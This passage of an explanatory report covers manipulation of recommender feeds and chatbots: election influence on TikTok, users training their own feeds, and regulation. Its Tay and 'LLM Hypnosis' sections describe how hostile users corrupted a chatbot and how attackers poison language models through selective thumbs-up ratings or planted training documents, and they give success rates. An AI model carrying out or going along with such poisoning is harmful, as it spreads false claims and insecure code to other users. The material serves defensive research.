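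The 140 million figure measures exposure and may include people who saw only one post in a month. Many of the posts were ordinary viral material, not political propaganda. The report therefore shows that a few foreign groups reached a huge audience, but not that they changed people's opinions. Facebook said it was already working on the problem when Allen wrote the report and had since introduced new policies and teams.

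### TikTok and Romania's presidential election

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent candidate, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with about 23% of the vote. Most polls had put him in single digits. He had declared no campaign spending and relied heavily on TikTok. On 6 December, two days before the run-off, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the election.

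The authorities' main evidence came from intelligence documents that the president declassified on 4 December. The documents described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the two weeks before the vote. Nearly 800 of these dated from 2016 but had been almost inactive until that November. According to the documents, one TikTok user had paid about $381,000 to people who promoted Georgescu, and influencers had received scripts and hashtags for apparently neutral videos about the qualities of a good president. Commenters then named Georgescu as the candidate who fitted the description.

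TikTok at first reported only small networks, including one of fewer than 100 accounts that promoted Georgescu. It later said it had removed more than 27,000 accounts that had used a seller of fake engagement to promote him and a far-right party. Romania's intelligence services also found coordinated activity, but it is unclear how much their list of accounts overlaps with TikTok's.

Who organised the campaign remains disputed. The documents suggested that a foreign state was involved and compared the methods with Russian operations elsewhere, but contained little public evidence tying Russia to the TikTok accounts. In December 2024, the Romanian news site Snoop reported that the tax authority had traced the money for one of the influencer campaigns to the National Liberal Party, which had its own candidate. The party said others had diverted its campaign to help Georgescu. If so, at least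 some of the videos came from real influencers who may not have known whom they were promoting.

The effect on TikTok's ranking is even less certain. Romanian officials complained that TikTok had not labelled Georgescu's videos as election material, and that this had given his videos an advantage over other candidates'. TikTok denied treating him differently. The European Commission opened an investigation into TikTok on 17 December 2024, covering the risk that coordinated or automated accounts could exploit its recommender.

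Outside researchers could not repeat the first round with the suspicious accounts removed. Before the rerun in May 2025, Global Witness tested new accounts that followed both remaining candidates and reported that TikTok showed them nearly three times as much far-right material as all other political content. Global Witness had no count of the videos available, and its test concerned a different stage of the election, so the result cannot establish what coordinated accounts did in November.

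Georgescu received about 2.1 million votes. To estimate how many of these resulted from the false engagement, researchers would need to know how many extra views it produced, who the viewers were and how many of them changed their votes. There is good evidence of an attempt to manipulate TikTok, but the public record does not include any of this information.

### Users who train their own feeds

Ordinary users can also act strategically. Someone who enjoys an occasional video of a quarrel may swipe past one because she fears that watching it will bring her twenty more, and the platform then wrongly records that she dislikes such videos.

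In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested how common such behaviour is by having 750 people use a music player the team had built. They told some participants that the player relied mainly on likes and dislikes, told others that it relied on listening time, and gave a third group no explanation. These explanations did not affect how the player chose songs, so differences between the groups had to come from participants' beliefs about it.

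People who thought likes and dislikes counted gave an average of 11.7 of them in a short session, while those who thought listening time counted gave 6.4. The researchers also told half of the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end. This half gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than the other half, skipped three more songs within a few seconds and spent less time on each song. They seem to have given up some enjoyment during the session to teach the system faster. Both older and younger participants did this.

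In a survey after the experiment, nearly half of the participants said they did similar things on real platforms. Some used private browsing or kept separate accounts for different moods, and others ignored songs they liked to avoid hearing too many like them. The experiment is strong evidence that people can adapt to a recommender, but its instructions drew participants' attention to how the recommender learned. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) expects most users to pick what they prefer at the moment without acting strategically. Both may be right, since a person who occasionally trains her feed may still click without thinking most of the time.

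### What strategic behaviour does to the data

Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, model the user and the platform as players in a repeated game. The platform commits to a recommendation method, and the user then chooses how to respond. A naive user does whatever is best for her at each moment, while a strategic one considers what the platform will show her later. The platform has several possible descriptions of the user and updates the probability of each after every response.

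Suppose a platform's model assigns equal probability to two descriptions of a user. Either she likes quarrels and watches 80% of videos that show them, or she dislikes them and watches 10%. She does like them, but she skips three in a row to keep them from taking over her feed. Under Bayes' rule, the estimated chance that she likes quarrels wrongly falls from 50% to about 1%.

Her strategy may help both her and the platform for now, because she gets a feed she enjoys and stays on the platform. But suppose the company changes the system so that it never shows more than one quarrel a day. She no longer has a reason to skip that quarrel, but the company would still predict from its old data that she will. Cen and colleagues prove that strategic behaviour can help a platform while its method stays the same, yet mislead it about how users would respond to a different method. Giving the platform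 a wider range of possible descriptions can even make its results worse.

The model assumes that users know exactly how the platform works, but real users do not. Cen and colleagues expect mistaken beliefs to make the problem worse. If someone wrongly thinks only likes matter, she may withhold likes from sexual videos but watch each one to the end, and so teach the system the opposite of what she intended.

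*Recommending to Strategic Users*, a 2023 paper by Andreas Haupt and colleagues, models new users who choose their first items to influence later recommendations. In the model, these users exaggerate how much their tastes differ from those of other groups. Someone with a minority interest may avoid popular videos that he would enjoy, because watching them could make the system treat him as an average user. A new feed could therefore look more divided than its audience's real tastes, even before the ranking has strengthened any difference.

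### Fans and other groups

People also try to influence other users' feeds. In a survey of 100 users reported in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025), 32 said they had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided doing so, to do this. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes research in which some TikTok users followed creators from marginalised groups and shared their content because they believed the platform suppresses these creators.

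Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, tested how much a group of fans could help a little-known musician. They took a public version of the system that the streaming service Deezer uses to suggest songs to continue a playlist, and trained it on a million Spotify playlists. Each simulated fan added the same new song to one playlist, and the researchers compared different ways of choosing where in the playlist to put it.

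Amplification here is the share of test playlists for which the system recommends the song, divided by the share of training playlists that the fans control. A value of 1 means the song gets recommendations in proportion to the fans' effort. The figures for political content use a chronological feed as the baseline, so the two sets of numbers are not comparable.

| Playlists controlled by fans | Random position: amplification | Coordinated position: amplification | Test playlists that receive the song, with coordination |
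|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (0.02%) | 0 | 22.8 | 0.46% |
| 1,000 (0.1%) | 3.4 | 16.4 | 1.6% |
| 2,000 (0.2%) | 4.3 | 10.7 | 2.1% |

Putting the song at the same fixed position in every playlist had almost no effect. The successful method chose the position based on how common the neighbouring songs were, so that each playlist supplied evidence where the system had little. With as few as 60 playlists, amplification could reach 25. Larger groups reached more listeners in total, but each additional playlist contributed less.

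The song's gains did little harm to other listeners or to any particular artist. However, the test used old playlists rather than a live service, so it could not show whether a company would detect the pattern or whether listeners would enjoy the song.

Coordinated fans and shilling companies both exploit a system's ability to learn a great deal from a small amount of consistent data. The fans use real accounts and may sincerely like the song, but Baumann and Mendler-Dünner point out that one person with many playlists or an already famous artist could use the same method. A political group that asks its supporters to like every video by a candidate falls somewhere between the fans and the shilling companies.

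### Steering TikTok with likes

Researchers have used automated likes to find out how easily a user can steer a feed. AutoLike, a program that Le, Elmalaki and colleagues (2025) describe in *AutoLike*, aims to move TikTok's feed toward a chosen subject and mood. In its full design, the program learns by trial and error whether to like, watch, share or skip each video. It earns a higher reward the closer the next video comes to the goal:

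reward = 1 − (distance from the goal ÷ greatest possible distance)

A classifier rates each video from 0 to 1 for how well it fits the subject and how sad it is. If the goal is a score of 1 on both, a video that scores 0.8 for subject and 0.6 for sadness is about 0.45 away. Dividing that by the greatest possible distance, about 1.41, and subtracting the result from 1 gives a reward of about 0.68.

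This learning would have required thousands of videos for each goal, and TikTok's defences against automated accounts interrupted long sessions. Le and colleagues therefore used a fixed rule for the live tests. The program liked a video if the classifier was confident enough that it matched the goal, and skipped it otherwise. After at least 100 videos, the program scrolled through another 50 without liking any. A control account skipped every video.

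| Goal | Matching videos compared with the control account |
|---|---|
| Pets | about 3 times as many |
| Sports | about 2 times as many |
| Sad videos on any subject | no clear difference |
| Sad videos on a chosen subject | 1.5 to 2 times as many |

For sad videos about mental health, the ratio was about 2 when the program stopped liking videos and rose to 3 by the end. The videos' topics included self-harm, depression and body image. Likes can thus lead an account to distressing material without searches or follows. The failure with general sadness suggests that TikTok's system responds more to subject than to mood, but Le and colleagues tested this only once.

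Each of the other goals also had only one run, so some of the differences could be chance. The classifier that chose which videos to like also counted the matches, and it judged the subject correctly in 81% of the videos the researchers checked. If it mistook comedy about therapy for videos about mental illness, it would steer recommendations toward the comedy and count those videos as matches.

### Do "not interested" buttons work?

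Pressing a button to reject a video is a clearer signal than skipping it. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, tested YouTube's buttons for its 2022 report *Does This Button Work?* with 22,722 volunteers, who installed a browser extension that added a button for rejecting recommended videos. Pressing it sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback for some volunteers and nothing for a control group. The researchers then counted how often YouTube recommended similar videos.

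| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, by Alexander Liu, Siqi Wu and Paul Resnick, reports a very different figure. Their automated accounts watched many videos on one subject and then tried to remove it from their recommendations. Pressing "not interested" on each new recommendation about the subject removed 88% of such videos from the homepage, more than any other method, but made little difference to the recommendations beside a video.

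The two results are compatible. The automated accounts pressed the button repeatedly and had no other interests to influence their recommendations, while Mozilla's volunteers pressed it when they liked and continued to watch YouTube normally. The button seems to work when pressed persistently but to do little when pressed occasionally. Many people may never press it, because 44% of the 300 American users whom Liu, Wu and Resnick surveyed did not know that it existed.

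YouTube objected to Mozilla's report, saying that its controls do not block whole subjects because doing so could create echo chambers. That reasoning is sensible for political opinions, but less convincing for someone trying to avoid videos about self-harm, who may want to block the whole subject with one press.

### Microsoft's Tay

Users can manipulate chatbots as well. On 23 March 2016, Microsoft put Tay, an experimental chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24, on Twitter. Within hours it was posting racist, antisemitic and sexual messages, and Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours.

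The public evidence is incomplete for the common claim that the chatbot Tay learned to write hateful posts from its users. Many of its worst posts came from a function that made it repeat whatever a user told it to, which requires no learning. But Tay also gave some offensive answers to ordinary questions, which repetition alone cannot explain.

Peter Lee, who led Microsoft's research division, wrote two days later that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" had exploited a vulnerability, which he did not identify. Microsoft had advertised that Tay would become smarter as people talked to it but never published how this worked. The program may have adjusted its model during the day, stored and reused users' phrases, or drawn some of the offensive answers from its original data.

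Tay is therefore clear evidence that hostile users can make a public chatbot produce extreme messages, but poor evidence about how training on feedback changes a model. To learn whether the users had changed Tay for everyone or only in their own conversations, Microsoft would have needed to ask it the same neutral questions from new accounts before and after the attack. More extreme answers after the attack would have meant that Tay had changed for everyone.

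### Ratings that alter a language model for everyone

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested whether users can cause this kind of lasting change through prompts and ratings alone. Their hypothetical attacker can only ask questions and press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, with no access to the company's computers and no way to write the training answers. The company later trains the model on everyone's ratings.

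The attack works because a language model can give different answers to the same request. The attacker writes a request that sometimes produces a false statement and sometimes a correct one, then approves only the false one. Training on this feedback makes the model more likely to produce the false statement, and some of this effect carries over to ordinary questions from other people.

Hillel and colleagues tested this attack on Zephyr-7B, a small public model, with three kinds of false or harmful output. Most tests used 2,000 ratings, 200 of them from the attacker.

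| Target | When choosing between two answers | When answering freely |
|---|---|---|
| Claim that an invented animal exists | 5% before, 51–65% after | Little effect with 2,000 ratings |
| False financial news | 34% before, 81% after | Little effect with 2,000 ratings |
| Insecure computer code | 53% after | 60% after |

The model's scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a company that relied on such tests would not have noticed.

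Asking the model to choose between two answers makes the attack look stronger than it would be in a normal conversation. A model that was guessing would choose the false answer half the time, so 51% means the trained model had become unsure more than it had adopted a new belief. When it answered freely, it mostly returned to what it had known before. Even after training on 10,000 ratings, half of them from the attacker, it repeated the false claim about the animal in only 16% of its answers.

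The insecure code is more worrying because the model wrote it in response to open requests. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen something a model already does than to teach it a new fact. If they are right, attackers might find it easier to make a chatbot more flattering or hostile than to make it treat an imaginary animal as real. They did not test political or sexual content, so this is only a possibility.

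The number of hostile ratings mattered more than their share. With false financial news, 100 hostile ratings mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones still led the model to choose the false answer 73% of the time. This fits a 2025 study by Alexandra Souly and colleagues, who poisoned the text from which models first learn language. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden fault in models of very different sizes, although the larger models were trained on far more clean text.

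A popular chatbot may receive millions of ratings, and nobody has shown that 100 hostile ones among so many would still affect the model. Companies can also limit how much one account contributes, remove near-identical conversations and decline to train on factual claims that only a few users approve. The training method matters too. With a different common method, the model chose the false claim about the animal in only about 11% of cases. Hillel and colleagues could not test the private safeguards of commercial systems, but they told the major companies about the weakness.

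## Changes that reduce the drift, and what they cost

A platform can sometimes make a feed less extreme by changing a single weight. Facebook did so when it stopped counting angry reactions, and X says it reduced ragebait by giving more weight to replies on friends' posts. Such changes take little work because the system already predicts every action in the ranking formula. But they help only if anger produces a distinct signal. Lowering the weight of all comments, for example, would penalise a friendly exchange between cousins as much as an angry argument.

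### Surveys, return visits and long tests

Platforms can also reward long comments, survey answers and purchases, which Moehring and colleagues point out are clearer signs of what someone wants than clicks. Mark Zuckerberg acknowledged in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking Facebook's rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content".

A platform can survey a small number of users about whether a post was worth their time, train a model to predict everyone else's answers, and add the prediction to the ranking score. With Twitter's 2023 weights, the holiday photograph in the earlier example scored 0.1175 and the train quarrel 0.415. Suppose the user has a 60% chance of saying the photograph was worth her time and a 30% chance of saying the same about the quarrel. The photograph would then rank first if the predicted survey answer had a weight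 above about 1, twice the weight of a like.

Surveys interrupt people, and most people ignore them. In the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues, ranking posts by what people said they wanted made feeds calmer but more one-sided.

A system can instead learn which recommendations bring people back a month later. Chai's chatbot experiment suggests this need not hurt a company, since the version that kept the most users after 30 days was not the one with the longest conversations. However, return visits are still a form of engagement, so someone who opens an app every night out of compulsion counts as a success. Training for longer-term results also gives the system more reward for changing its users' tastes.

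Moehring and colleagues recommend testing all such changes with holdout experiments, which keep some users on the old version for at least 12 months. Suppose a company makes 50 changes in a year and each reduces users' satisfaction by 0.1%. A two-week test would probably not detect any one of these losses, but together they would amount to about 5%, which a comparison with the holdout group could reveal. The company would have to publish the combined results and submit them to an independent auditor. One drawback is that the holdout group goes without improvements for at least a year. The experiments also don't measure how creators respond.

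Companies have little reason to run such tests while they reward product teams for short-term gains. Moehring and colleagues therefore want platforms to disclose how they evaluate those teams, as well as the weights in their formulas.

### Approval from opposing groups

Another change to the reward, often called bridging-based ranking, favours posts that people on opposing sides both approve of. A simple version multiplies the two sides' approval rates. The invented figures below are for a platform with 800 left-leaning and 200 right-leaning users.

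| Post | Approval on the left | Approval on the right | Approval among all users | Cross-group score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a right-wing party | 90% | 10% | 74% | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |
| Quarrel on the train | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 |
| Guide to a new local tax | 60% | 55% | 59% | 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.33 |

Ranking by overall approval puts the attack first because the larger group likes it. The cross-group score puts the attack last and the quarrel first, because both sides enjoy the quarrel equally. The rule reduces partisan hostility but not sensational or sexual material that appeals across party lines.

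The best-known use of the idea is Community Notes on X, where users write short corrections to misleading posts. X shows a note publicly only if people who have tended to disagree in their past ratings agree that it is helpful. Most proposed notes are never shown publicly. The system selects corrections, so its results are limited evidence of what would happen if a platform ranked a whole feed this way.

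The closest field evidence comes from experiments that identify divisive posts by their text. Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile posts down X's feed, which slightly warmed participants' feelings toward the other party. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* cites an early test in which moving anti-democratic posts down the feed did not measurably reduce engagement. Neither result shows what a platform would gain or lose over a year.

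Cross-group ranking is also unfair to some content. A true report that one side refuses to believe would score badly, as would a campaign for the rights of an unpopular minority. The platform must also decide which groups count as opposed, which is harder in a country with six parties than in one with two.

### Feeds ranked by chosen values

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, by Farnaz Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, describes a system that lets users make some of these decisions. A language model labels each post for Schwartz's nineteen values. The user gives each value a positive or negative weight, and the system ranks posts by the weighted total.

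The researchers tested this on participants' own X feeds. In the first experiment, 141 people filled in a questionnaire, and the system derived the weights from their answers. In the second, 250 people set the weights themselves and watched the feed change. Participants then saw the new feed and X's usual one, both unlabelled, and had to identify which followed their values. They could tell the two apart, but this became harder as they combined more values, until the difficulty levelled off.

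Across 188 of these feeds, the average Kendall's tau with X's own ranking, a measure of how closely two rankings agree, was 0.06. On average, about 53% of pairs of posts appeared in the same order in both feeds, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The experiments are good evidence that users can recognise the effects of such controls. They did not test whether people would keep using these feeds, and few people may want to adjust nineteen settings. Some users would also choose values that make their feeds more provocative. Allowing this is reasonable for the sake of free choice, but it means the method does not guarantee less extreme content. The researchers also warn that a platform or government could set the weights for everyone and impose its own values.

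### Limits on repetition

Changes to the feedback loop keep the same reward but interrupt its effects. One such change is exploration, which in a simulation by De Pasquale and colleagues only partly moderated users' opinions and reduced engagement. Choosing items at random also shows users more of whatever creators mass-produce.

A more targeted method limits how often similar items appear. TikTok uses what it calls dispersion models to break up runs of videos that its rules allow but that may be harmful in large numbers. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, found that the company's 2025 risk report does not specify how much repetition TikTok tolerates.

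A rule that allows one video in five on the same subject would still allow 60 videos about weight loss in a session of 300. If the system treats sadness, loneliness and body image as separate subjects, it could also alternate between them without breaking the rule. A stricter limit would prevent this, but it would frustrate someone who wants to watch 20 videos about repairing bicycles. The platform could avoid that by applying the stricter limit only to certain subjects, but it would have to list them.

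TikTok has also published little evidence that the method works. Isola notes that the company supports its estimate of the remaining risk with the number of videos it removed for breaking its rules. Dispersion applies to videos that stay up, so that number doesn't measure how often a user still receives one sad video after another. A better measure would be the number of similar videos in each user's session, with and without the limit.

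### Resets and feeds without ranking

TikTok and Instagram let users reset their recommendations. The system then treats them much like new users and starts learning their preferences again. This can help people who have lost interest in a subject but keep receiving videos about it. However, they also lose recommendations they liked, and their old feed may return if they linger on the same videos. A reset also doesn't change what platforms show new users, which in some tests included sexual material.

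A chronological feed removes the learned ranking. In the experiment by Guess and colleagues, it made Facebook more civil, but people saw more untrustworthy content and spent much less time there. A chronological feed also still shows posts from accounts that the ranking led someone to follow.

Moehring and colleagues argue that laws that give people only a choice between today's ranking and a chronological feed leave out better designs. A chronological option is still worth having because it serves people who want it, has no downside for those who don't, and gives researchers a baseline.

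### Safeguards for chatbots

Companies that train chatbots on users' ratings can limit how many ratings they use from each account. If a company used no more than five per account, the 200 hostile ratings in most of Hillel and colleagues' tests would require 40 accounts instead of one. The company would lose some useful ratings from its most active users.

A second check looks for approved answers that are harmful. Such filters worked only partly in experiments by Williams and colleagues. A stricter filter would catch more harmful answers but also throw out good ones, such as frank advice about drug doses to someone who will take the drug anyway.

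Because filters miss things, developers also need to test the finished model. One simple way to test for flattery is to ask the same question twice, with the simulated user stating opposite opinions. A model that agrees both times is probably telling people what they want to hear. Tests for manipulation have to include simulated users who are vulnerable to it, and developers should report the results for those users separately. If a chatbot gave harmful advice to 1% of ordinary users and 60% of a vulnerable group that made up 2% of the total, the average would be only about 2.2%.

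The main drawback of these tests is that a company may have to hold back a model its users like, such as the flattering version of GPT-4o.

### The European Union's case against TikTok

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to assess the risks of their recommenders and take effective steps to reduce those risks. These platforms must also offer a version of each recommender that does not use profiling, so it doesn't rely on data about the individual user. This version can show everyone the same popular videos instead of a chronological feed, and its formula for popularity can still give a large bonus for likes and shares.

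On 6 November 2026 the European Commission, which enforces these rules against the largest platforms, announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's main feed breaks them by leading users into "rabbit holes". According to Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*, the Commission believes that TikTok did not properly assess the risk of repeatedly showing people videos about sadness, isolation or body image, and that its efforts to vary the feed do too little. The Commission also found that TikTok's algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to what users say they want, so pressing "not interested" may not change much.

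The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on users' explicit preferences, improve its controls, test its algorithm regularly and stop using viewing time to recommend videos. The last change, which would be the most drastic, would stop the system from counting time spent watching in horror as interest. It would also remove most of the data, since few recommendations lead to a like. A feed that learned mainly from likes would adapt more slowly and probably show more videos that are popular overall. It could still lead people to distressing material, since the automated accounts in Le and colleagues' study reached sad videos by liking them.

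TikTok told Reuters that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Engadget's *The EU accuses TikTok's 'rabbit hole' algorithm of breaching its content rules* (2026). The company said it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. It can respond in writing before the Commission makes a final decision, which could include a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

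This is one of several open disputes. In February 2026 the Commission made a preliminary finding against TikTok's "addictive design", including infinite scroll and autoplay. TikTok called the finding "categorically false", according to Computer Weekly's *European Commission*. In July the Commission reached a similar view of Facebook and Instagram. It asked their owner, Meta, to turn off both features by default and make recommendations less dependent on engagement, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of risking mental health with addictive designs*. By mid-November neither company had received a final decision on these points.

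A case can also end without a fine. In December 2025, TikTok settled the advertising transparency part of the investigation by making binding commitments, according to Society for Computers & Law's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA*.

A precise ban can succeed and still miss much of its target. The DSA forbids platforms to show children advertisements based on profiling, and Solarova and colleagues found no sign that TikTok did so with the advertisements it sells. But posts in which influencers and brands promoted products, which the law's definition of an advertisement does not cover, were closely matched to the simulated children's interests. The match was five to eight times stronger than for ordinary advertisements shown to adults, though the exact ratio is uncertain because the study used only three pairs of accounts. A ban on one engagement signal could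 have the same weakness if a platform can replace that signal with another.

### New European proposals and the British codes

Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, argues that the EU needs binding rules on design and that quick fixes to one platform are not enough. Two proposals would partly do this. The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission published on 11 November 2026, would let users switch off features such as endless scrolling, but critics in the European Parliament say few people will find the switch. The Social Democrats want non-personalised recommendations to be the default, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*.

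The KIDS Act, proposed in September, would restrict social media accounts for children under 15 and require safeguards for recommenders that profile minors. It would also cover chatbots. National Law Review's *EU KIDS Act* (2026) describes measures to prevent emotional dependency and the misuse of a child's earlier conversations. The European Parliament and the member states have yet to approve either proposal.

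Britain already has more specific rules for children's feeds. Ofcom's children's codes took effect in July 2025 under the Online Safety Act. Under the codes, services with risky recommenders should keep pornography and material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders out of children's feeds. They should also show children less content that is violent or hateful, and let children reject what they don't want to see. A company can use other methods if they protect children equally well.

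These rules require platforms to know which users are children, so adults may have to prove their age. They also do little for adults who receive the same material. It is too early to say how well the codes work. Small tests have still found sexual material on children's TikTok accounts, and Ofcom has not finished its investigation of the company. The government has announced a social media ban for under-16s, as LaCasse reports in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*.

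### American lawsuits and the free-speech objection

In the United States, much of the pressure comes from private lawsuits. A law called Section 230 generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so plaintiffs argue that the product's design harmed them. Thousands of such cases are pending, and one of the best known ended in favour of a young plaintiff in March 2026, according to Digitec's *EU Commission sees addiction risk with Instagram and Facebook*. Such a verdict can make a company pay for harm, but it does not specify which ranking would be acceptable. It also concerns one person's injuries, so it is weak evidence of how a feed affects users in general.

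States have also passed laws. Moehring and colleagues count more than 75 bills on social media algorithms in 35 states in 2023 and 2024. More than a dozen became law, and companies or their allies challenged many of those in court. In November 2026, Google, Meta and TikTok sued California over a law that would keep users under 16 away from "addictive features".

The companies' strongest legal argument is that ranking is a form of speech. The First Amendment prevents the government from choosing a newspaper's front page. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that it also protects platforms when they select and order posts according to their own standards. The Court left open whether this applies to a feed that responds only to users' behaviour.

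Treating recommendations as a platform's own speech can also expose the platform to liability. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a mother sued after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting a choking challenge. A federal appeals court held that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech. Section 230 protects platforms from liability for other people's speech, so the court allowed the mother's claims over the recommendations to proceed.

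The objection has merit outside American law too. Most of the videos in the Commission's TikTok case are legal, and some of the people posting about depression are looking for support or offering it. A rule that ranks their videos lower makes those videos harder to find, even if nobody deletes them. The danger is greater with political content, because an official who can order platforms to show less "extreme" material can also decide which opponents count as extreme.

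Rules about signals and user choice carry less of this risk than rules about subject matter. A government that restricts how platforms use viewing time does not have to judge any video, although the restriction would still affect some kinds of video more than others. Moehring and colleagues designed their main recommendations with American law in mind and concentrated on disclosure, choice, testing and defaults for minors. Their proposal to require platforms to serve every user's long-term interests by default is only for other countries.
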